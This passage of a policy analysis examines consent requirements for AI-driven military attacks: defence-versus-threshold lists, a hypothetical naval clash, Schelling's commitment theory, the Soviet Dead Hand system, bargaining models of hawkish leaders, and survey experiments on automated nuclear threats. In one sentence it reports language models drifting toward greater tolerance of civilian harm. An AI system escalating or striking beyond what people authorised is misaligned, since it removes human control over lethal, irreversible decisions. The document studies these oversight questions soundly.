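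Unlike a duty officer, members depend on voters, and they can ask what retaliation would do to particular cities. Asking helps only if they have a source other than the leader's briefing. Secrecy weakens their accountability, because voters cannot punish a vote they never hear about. Publishing each member's vote within a few weeks would restore some accountability. In the United States, such a panel would face the same doubts under the Chadha ruling as Stone's committee.

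### Free defence, consent at thresholds

Scharre notes that a government can tell a naval officer to defend his ship without starting a war, and the officer will roughly understand what that means. Scharre doubts that an AI system would understand the consequences as well. This design replaces the vague instruction with two lists.

The first list contains what machines may do without consent: shoot down incoming missiles and drones, disconnect their own side's infected computers, retreat, or cease fire. The second contains the thresholds that require consent, such as the first attack on enemy territory, on people, on a power grid or on any system connected with nuclear weapons. Software compares every proposed action with both lists and holds any action that is on neither. The ratifier may be a commander for the lower thresholds and a legislative panel for the higher ones.

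The ratifier therefore receives few requests, each when the consequences are about to become much more serious. The lists also match the waiting test, because a needless interception usually does little harm, while a needless strike on a city does a great deal.

A series of small attacks can evade a consent threshold that applies to each attack separately. If consent is required only for an attack likely to kill more than ten people, 12 attacks that kill nine each will kill 108 without anyone having to approve one. A running total would catch this, because every further attack would need consent once expected deaths over three days passed a set figure. It would also catch the slow rise in tolerance for civilian harm that Drinkall found in language models.

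A clash may also skip the thresholds. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI-enabled activity short of open war could turn a minor crisis into a major one without passing through the usual stages. It also raises the question of how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be. The answer is unknown, which is a good reason to put data centres on the second list.

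Finally, the enemy may see a defensive act as preparation for an attack. Jamming a radar protects one's own aircraft, but air forces also do it before attacking. Jamming should therefore need consent if it reaches into the other country.

### Buying time

Some measures make all of these designs easier by lowering D. Forces that can survive a first attack let a leader wait for better evidence, as do dispersed aircraft, spare communications, a large stock of interceptors and greater distance between forces. These measures take years and a lot of money to provide. They give a ratifier more time to ask for information about costs but don't provide that information, and a leader may use the stronger position to attack instead of waiting.

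Governments could also agree before a crisis on the terms of a pause. Either side could call one after an incident, and both would stop launching attacks for two hours while keeping their sensors on. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 would be an obvious way to call it. Negotiating the terms might take months, but because they would already be settled when an incident occurred, starting a pause would take minutes.

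A pause would be easier to verify than a limit on software, because radar can show whether the other side's drones are still coming but not what a model would decide. Radar also cannot show whether hackers have stopped. A losing side might call a pause just to bring up more weapons, so the agreement would have to limit how often each side could call one.

### One clash under five rules

In a hypothetical case, two countries, Arvia and Belmark, share a disputed strait. Arvia patrols it with unmanned boats and one supply ship with 30 sailors aboard. Eight Belmark drones turn towards the ship from 2 km away. At 150 km/h, they will reach it in 48 seconds. Arvia's software estimates a 95 per cent chance of an attack.

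Two minutes later, computers at Arvia's main port fail, and its drone base loses contact with the capital for three hours. At minute five, software at the base attributes both events to Belmark. It recommends sending 60 drones to the airfield 100 km away that launched the eight, and carrying out a cyber attack on the airfield's power supply, which also serves a town.

The software is wrong. Belmark's drones had lost their satellite link and were following a faulty route home, and a criminal gang had attacked the port. Belmark works out what happened to its drones and sends Arvia's government an explanation at minute 50. Arvia's engineers identify the gang on the second day.

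| Rule | First minute | First hour | Third day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation that covers launch sites | Boats shoot down the drones | Power fails at minute five, and the strike lands at minute 45 | War |
| Hold unless approved | An officer approves interception after 30 seconds | The strike request cannot reach the capital, so the base holds | Talks |
| Act now, with a 24-hour deadline | Boats shoot down the drones | Power fails at minute five, and the strike lands at minute 45 | War, which parliament approved after Belmark retaliated |
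| Panel on call for attacks | Boats defend the ship under standing orders | Ministers learn of the request by satellite phone, and the panel is still questioning them at minute 50 | Talks |
| Free defence, consent at thresholds | Boats shoot down the drones | Software disconnects the port's computers, and both attacks wait for consent | Talks, if neither side takes many small steps |

Under prior authorisation, the outcome depends on wording that a ratifier approved months earlier. If the order had covered interception but not launch sites, Arvia would have held back. Under the rule that lets forces act immediately, the drones would have turned around at minute 35 if the deadline had been 30 minutes, with ten minutes to spare. The town would still have lost electricity, because the cyber attack was already over.

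Requiring approval before every action kept the peace partly by luck. If the port had failed a few minutes earlier and cut off the ship as well, nobody could have approved the interception. If the base had kept its connection, the officer in charge would have seen a 95 per cent estimate with no mention of the town, and might well have approved both attacks.

Now suppose the software was right and Belmark has a second wave ready to leave the airfield at minute 60. With prior authorisation, or by acting now, Arvia destroys much of it on the ground. Under the other rules, Arvia must face it in the air unless consent comes within about 15 minutes. The strike drones need 40 minutes to arrive, so they must leave by minute 20, and the panel might not have assembled by then.

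Whether waiting was a mistake depends on how many interceptors Arvia's boats have left. If they have plenty, the second wave might add a loss of 20, and by the waiting test Arvia was right to hold. If they used nearly all of them on the first eight drones, the second wave might add 100, and Arvia should have struck. At minute five, nobody in Arvia can tell whether Belmark really attacked, but the boats' commander can count the remaining interceptors.

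## Does needing consent weaken a state's threats?

The test for when to wait assumes the enemy's plans are fixed. But an enemy may demand more if it knows that its opponent has to hold a vote before attacking, so a consent requirement could hurt a state even in crises where nobody fires. Some strategists go further and argue that a state gains by handing the decision to somebody, or something, that doesn't suffer from war. This argument explains why a country might refuse a requirement that would benefit both sides if they shared it. But it is sound mainly for threats to start a war in order to win a concession, and a legislature's consent can make other threats more believable.

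### The advantage of having no choice

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

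A state may threaten to start a ruinous war over a small encroachment, but if the threat fails, the state has no reason to carry it out, and the enemy knows this. One of Schelling's remedies is to hand the decision to an agent who is rewarded for carrying out the threat and suffers none of the further consequences. If the enemy believes the agent will act, it gives in, and the agent never has to act. A machine that launches under fixed conditions seems ideal for this role because it has no stake in the outcome. A ratification requirement instead leaves the final decision to people who would lose a great deal in the war.

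Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment* describes several real proposals of this kind. Some people wanted to give German troops nuclear weapons because they thought the Germans would be less reluctant than Americans to use them. Others wanted to let American commanders abroad decide on nuclear use, partly because they expected the commanders to be bolder than hesitant civilians. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling suspected that Khrushchev then had no missiles that could reach Washington.

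Schelling did not want the United States to copy Khrushchev. He doubted that a government that must appear responsible could keep seeming impulsive about its gravest decisions. His critics doubt his wider theory. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that he misrepresented what happened in Cuba and Vietnam, two of his main examples.

### What Dead Hand did

In most accounts, the Soviet system Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, left the last decision to launch nuclear weapons to a person, even though it is the usual example of a machine with that power.

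The journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), says the system lay half dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether its links to the leadership still worked. If they did not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) also describes this transfer of authority.

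In an earlier account, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Bruce Blair (1993) described a more automated system. He wrote that a small team only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. Special rockets would then fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, sending launch orders to the missiles and bypassing their crews. In a test on 13 November 1984, one such rocket relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

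The two accounts differ on how much choice the people in the bunker had. Thompson (2009) asked Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped build the system, what he would do if he were alone there. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button," an answer that makes sense only if the officer could refuse.

Dead Hand is also a poor example of Schelling's strategy, because a commitment can deter only an enemy who knows about it, and the Soviet government kept the system secret. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that the Soviets kept it secret because they feared the Americans would disable it, and that they built it partly "to deter themselves". A leader who received an unclear warning could switch the system on and wait, since retaliation would follow even if he died. In the waiting test's terms, this reduced the extra loss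 from delay.

So Dead Hand may have made a hasty launch less likely while the leaders were alive. If they died, it would have kept a human in control, but that person would have been unelected and might have had few people left to answer to. The United States had a less automated equivalent. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

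Perimeter may still exist. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a Russian news report that Russia has modernised the system. The report is based on an interview with a former missile-forces chief.

### The case for an American version

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave a president less time to respond, and an enemy might be tempted to attack if it expects to kill the president before he can give an order. Lowther and McGiffin suggested that an AI-based system could detect an attack and direct the response fast enough, following decisions made in advance. Such a system might give a duty officer less of a role than the Soviet Dead Hand did.

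The concern about a surprise attack on the leadership is reasonable, but there are safer ways to deal with it. For example, a successor could retaliate from submarines hours later. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think that strengthening forces that can survive an attack is the surest protection, and they warn that an automated system could malfunction or be hacked.

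The proposal also concerns retaliation, which most consent rules already leave to the president. A legislature could consent even to an automatic response by voting on the machine's instructions in peacetime.

### Choosing a hawk

The objection is stronger for a country that wants concessions. Jackson and Morelli ask how biased a leader an unbiased citizen would want. If neither side can pay for peace, she wants an unbiased leader (a bias of 1), who would make the same choices she would. But if countries can make payments and keep their promises, a more biased leader may obtain money from the other side.

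Their example uses the same numbers as the earlier case of the leader with a bias of 3: two countries with wealth of 100, even odds, C at 0.1 and G at 0.4. Each country chooses a leader with a bias of 1 or 3.

| Bias of A's leader | Bias of B's leader | Outcome | Unbiased citizens of A | Unbiased citizens of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Peace without payment | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | B pays A 10 | gain 10 | lose 10 |
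| 1 | 3 | A pays B 10 | lose 10 | gain 10 |
| 3 | 3 | War | lose 10 | lose 10 |

Jackson and Morelli compare this to the game of Hawk-Dove, in which one side threatens and the other gives way. With their numbers, however, the dove gains nothing by giving way, because its citizens lose 10 whether it pays or fights. A country that faces a hawk can therefore choose a hawk of its own without losing more. A bias of 3 never does worse than a bias of 1, and it does better against an unbiased neighbour.

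This changes if the hawk is slightly less greedy. A leader with a bias of 2.5 would accept 8, so the other country loses 8 by paying and 10 by fighting. The other country's citizens then have a reason to keep an unbiased leader, although they would still prefer that their own country had the hawk instead.

Jackson and Morelli generalise the example in their Proposition 5. They call a pair of biases an equilibrium if neither country's unbiased citizens could gain by changing only their own leader's bias. If each side has some chance of winning, at least one equilibrium avoids war. In every such equilibrium, both biases are at least 1 and at least one is higher, so two unbiased leaders are never an equilibrium. With the numbers above, the peaceful equilibria satisfy

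B_h (B_d − 0.5) = 1.5

where B_h, the bias of the more hawkish leader, is at least 1.5 and B_d, the other leader's bias, is at least 1. Biases of 3 and 1 lead to a payment of 10. Biases of 2 and 1.25 lead to a payment of 5, because the paying leader is now somewhat more willing to fight. If both leaders have a bias of 1.5, there is peace without any payment, but both are on the verge of wanting war.

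War can also be an equilibrium, but only if it would cost each country less than its chance of winning times the other's wealth. That condition holds here because 10 is less than 50. Jackson and Morelli find these equilibria less plausible, since each country chooses an extreme hawk only because it expects the other to do so. If one country chooses first, it picks the highest bias that still avoids war.

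If two countries have equal wealth and even odds of winning, war is no longer an equilibrium once it would destroy at least half of each country's wealth (C ≥ 0.5). At C = 0.5, war costs unbiased citizens 50, while even the most extreme hawk can demand no more than 20, so giving way is clearly better than fighting. That should reassure people about nuclear threats, but it also makes committing first very tempting.

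### Why some chosen hawks end up at war

Countries choose leaders, and program machines, before they know what the next crisis will look like. Jackson and Morelli show how, as a result, a sensible choice of a hawkish leader can occasionally lead to war. Suppose G will be 0.4 with probability λ and 0.6 otherwise, and one country must choose its leader before finding out which. The neighbour then chooses an unbiased leader, who will pay at most 10 in either case.

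A leader with a bias of 3 accepts 10 if G is 0.4. If G is 0.6, victory is worth more and he demands almost 17, which leads to war. A leader with a bias of 2 accepts 5 if G is 0.4 and 10 if G is 0.6, so he never goes to war. The expected gain to the hawk's citizens is 20λ − 10 with a bias of 3 and 10 − 5λ with a bias of 2. They do better with the more hawkish leader if λ is above 0.8.

If λ is 0.9, the leader with a bias of 3 is worth 8 to them and the leader with a bias of 2 is worth 5.5, so they choose the first and accept a 10 per cent chance of war. Nobody has misjudged the odds, and both sides know the true stakes by the time the dispute begins. Jackson and Morelli point out that the possibility of enforceable payments can therefore indirectly cause war, because it gives countries a reason to choose hawks.

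An automated threat could make this worse. A hawkish leader might change his mind if he saw that the other side could not meet his demand, but a machine with fixed instructions would still carry out the threat.

### Refusing a rule that would help both sides

Now suppose both countries already have leaders with a bias of 3, and each can require an unbiased legislature to approve any attack. A country with this requirement acts as if its leader had a bias of 1. If both adopt it, they avoid a war and each is better off by 10.

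But neither country has a good reason to adopt the rule first. If it adopts the rule alone, it gives up 10 to its neighbour, which is no better than fighting. If its neighbour has already adopted the rule, it can refuse to follow and gain 10. In this example, refusing never leaves a country worse off and sometimes leaves it better off. If the neighbour's hawk demanded less, or war were more destructive, adopting the rule alone would be better than both countries having hawks, but each would still want the other to be the one to adopt it.

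This reasoning depends on threats winning concessions. If they usually fail, a hawk raises the risk of war and brings in little money. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann that found little evidence that nuclear weapons help countries with anything beyond self-defence, because threats to use them for other purposes are so hard to believe. Automation is supposed to make such threats more believable.

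### Do people give in to automated threats?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on the British public and members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, people control the weapons. In the other, Putin announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

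The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 British adults. The automated threat raised their average estimate of the chance of Russian nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Even so, support for crossing it was between 42 and 47 per cent in every version.

That study may have exaggerated the effect by stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for a second study of about 1,060 adults in February 2024. In October 2024 they showed both versions, in random order, to 117 MPs.

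| Effect of automating the threat | 800 adults | About 1,060 adults | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change, about 39% either way |
| Support for crossing the red line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

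Oddly, the MPs became less willing to defy Russia without finding its threat more believable. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters. Both are plausible, but the study did not test them.

The public's greater fear of accidents could help the side making the threat, since a frightened opponent may back down, but the risk of an accident would be real. Suppose automation raises the chance of winning a concession worth 10 units by nine percentage points, an average gain of 0.9. If a mistaken launch would do 1,000 units of harm, an added accident risk of one in 1,000 would outweigh that gain.

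A real government would also find it hard to prove that it had automated anything, since it would not show an enemy its launch software. A leader could claim to have an automatic system while secretly keeping control, as Khrushchev may have done. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that because leaders could bluff this way, honest claims are less believable too.

A state can also make a threat more credible in other ways, such as by making it explicit. In *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, 35 per cent of the first sample thought nuclear use likely after a vague warning from Putin, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not.

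The experiments' main limitation as evidence on ratification requirements is that they compared the machine with Putin, who needs nobody's consent. They do not show how the British would react to a threat that a foreign legislature had approved, or still had to approve.

### When a vote makes a threat more believable

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz gave a reason to think that needing approval could make threats more credible in "Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises" (1998). A foreign enemy cannot easily tell whether a government is bluffing. But an opposition party also knows something about the country's willingness to fight, and it wants to win the next election, so it has less reason to support a bluff. Its public support is therefore better evidence that the government means the threat, while its objection gives the enemy reason to doubt it. A government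 that expects this will bluff less often.

Suppose a government wants to make 100 threats but would carry out only 40, so the other 60 are bluffs. An enemy who hears one should think it 40 per cent likely to be genuine. Now suppose the legislature must approve each threat, and it approves 36 of the genuine ones but only 12 of the bluffs. Of the 48 approved threats, 75 per cent are genuine. The government has lost four genuine threats and most of its bluffs, but the enemy has much more reason to believe the threats it still makes.

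Schultz wrote about opposition parties in general, so applying his argument to a binding vote extends it. The argument also holds only if legislators sometimes refuse consent. An enemy learns very little from the approval of a parliament that approves everything, or one that has rallied behind its leader without looking at the evidence.

Backing down may become harder once a legislature has consented. In January 1955, Congress voted by 410 to 3 in the House and 85 to 3 in the Senate to let President Dwight Eisenhower use force to defend Formosa (now usually called Taiwan). Schelling thought the main audience was the Soviet bloc. In his view, the vote and an accompanying treaty strengthened the existing US commitment rather than just announcing it, because the United States could no longer abandon the island without a severe loss of prestige.

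The vote took only days, and it shows that democratic consent can serve the same purpose as Schelling's agent without removing people from the decision. But consent has some of the same dangers. A country that has staked its reputation on a promise may fight a war it would otherwise avoid, and Congress did not repeal the resolution until 1974. Schelling also warned that Congress would weaken such promises by making too many of them.

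Threats to resist an invasion are easier to believe, since most enemies expect a country to defend itself. Laws can reinforce that expectation. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. A country could keep a rule like that for defence and still require a vote before attacking anyone.

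### Consent to war and consent to a settlement

A legislature that can reject a settlement affects bargaining very differently from one that can reject a war. Schelling observed in 1956 that American negotiators have a firm position if the law limits what they can concede and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it. The political scientist Robert Putnam developed the idea in "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988), where he called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a "win-set". A smaller win-set can bring a negotiator better terms, but it also makes the two sides more likely to fail to agree.

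Fearon's territorial dispute illustrates both effects. Both states prefer a settlement to war if the first state gets between 50 and 70. If the first state's parliament will reject anything below 65, only settlements between 65 and 70 remain. But if the second state's parliament also refuses to let the first have more than 60, no settlement can pass in both. Dutta (2024) models Schelling's theory formally and finds that bargainers either agree at once or make incompatible demands, which lead to delay and then to concessions that hurt the side making them.

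Humphreys traces the conjecture that hawkish constituencies strengthen negotiators back to Schelling. He finds that disagreement within a negotiator's own side helps on issues where the two negotiators disagree, but that unity at home is better on issues where they agree.

A country can therefore be both slow to attack and hard to coerce. Suppose the dove in Jackson and Morelli's example needs its parliament's consent both to attack and to pay, and the parliament will never approve a payment above 5. A neighbour that knows this in advance does best to choose a leader with a bias of 2, who will accept 5. But if the neighbour already has a leader with a bias of 3, he demands 10, the parliament refuses, and war follows.

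The parliament also has a credibility problem. A payment of 6 would hurt its citizens less than a war that costs them 10, so if it acts in their interests, it may give in. A legal limit would be more convincing if nobody could change it during the crisis, but then it could block a bargain that nearly everyone wanted.

The effect of requiring consent depends on the action, which matters when a government decides what its machines may do without approval. Requiring consent for a permanent concession of territory may protect a country from coercion, but requiring it for a two-hour ceasefire would only make a clash harder to stop.

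### What would reciprocal adoption need?

If each country wants the other to accept a consent requirement first, both could pass laws that take effect on the same day, each on the condition that the other's does too. A treaty could set the date. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a similar but narrower measure, a binding ban on automated nuclear launch that each country would also write into its own law. They would add a public threat of sanctions against any country caught building such a system.

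Other countries can check a requirement for a public vote more easily than a limit on software, because they can see whether the vote took place. However, a machine could already have permission to act without their knowing, so the law would have to cover standing authorisations as well as attacks ordered during a crisis. A rival would find it harder to trust secret consent by a small panel.

Both countries would also need ratifiers who can refuse. If one country's legislature depends on voters and the other's depends on the leader it is supposed to check, the same legal text restrains only the first country. An autocracy might have a party committee or a group of commanders who could refuse, but they might be just as biased as the leader, and foreigners would struggle to find out.

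Finally, each side must expect to lose something by abandoning the rule. Suppose a country gains 10 in the current crisis by dropping the rule, but its rival then drops it too and both lose 10 in every later crisis. Keeping the rule is worthwhile if the country gives each crisis at least half as much weight as the one before it. A leader who expects to leave office before the next crisis may give it less weight than that.

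Such an agreement is easier to keep if states expect it to last longer, but it can also be harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon models states that first bargain over terms and then decide whether to honour them. If the terms will last for decades, each state has more reason to hold out for better ones. Two rivals could therefore start with a trial of a few years, covering only attacks that machines launch without a human order. They would have less reason to hold out for better terms, but also less to lose by cheating near the end, so they would need to negotiate the renewal well before the trial expired.
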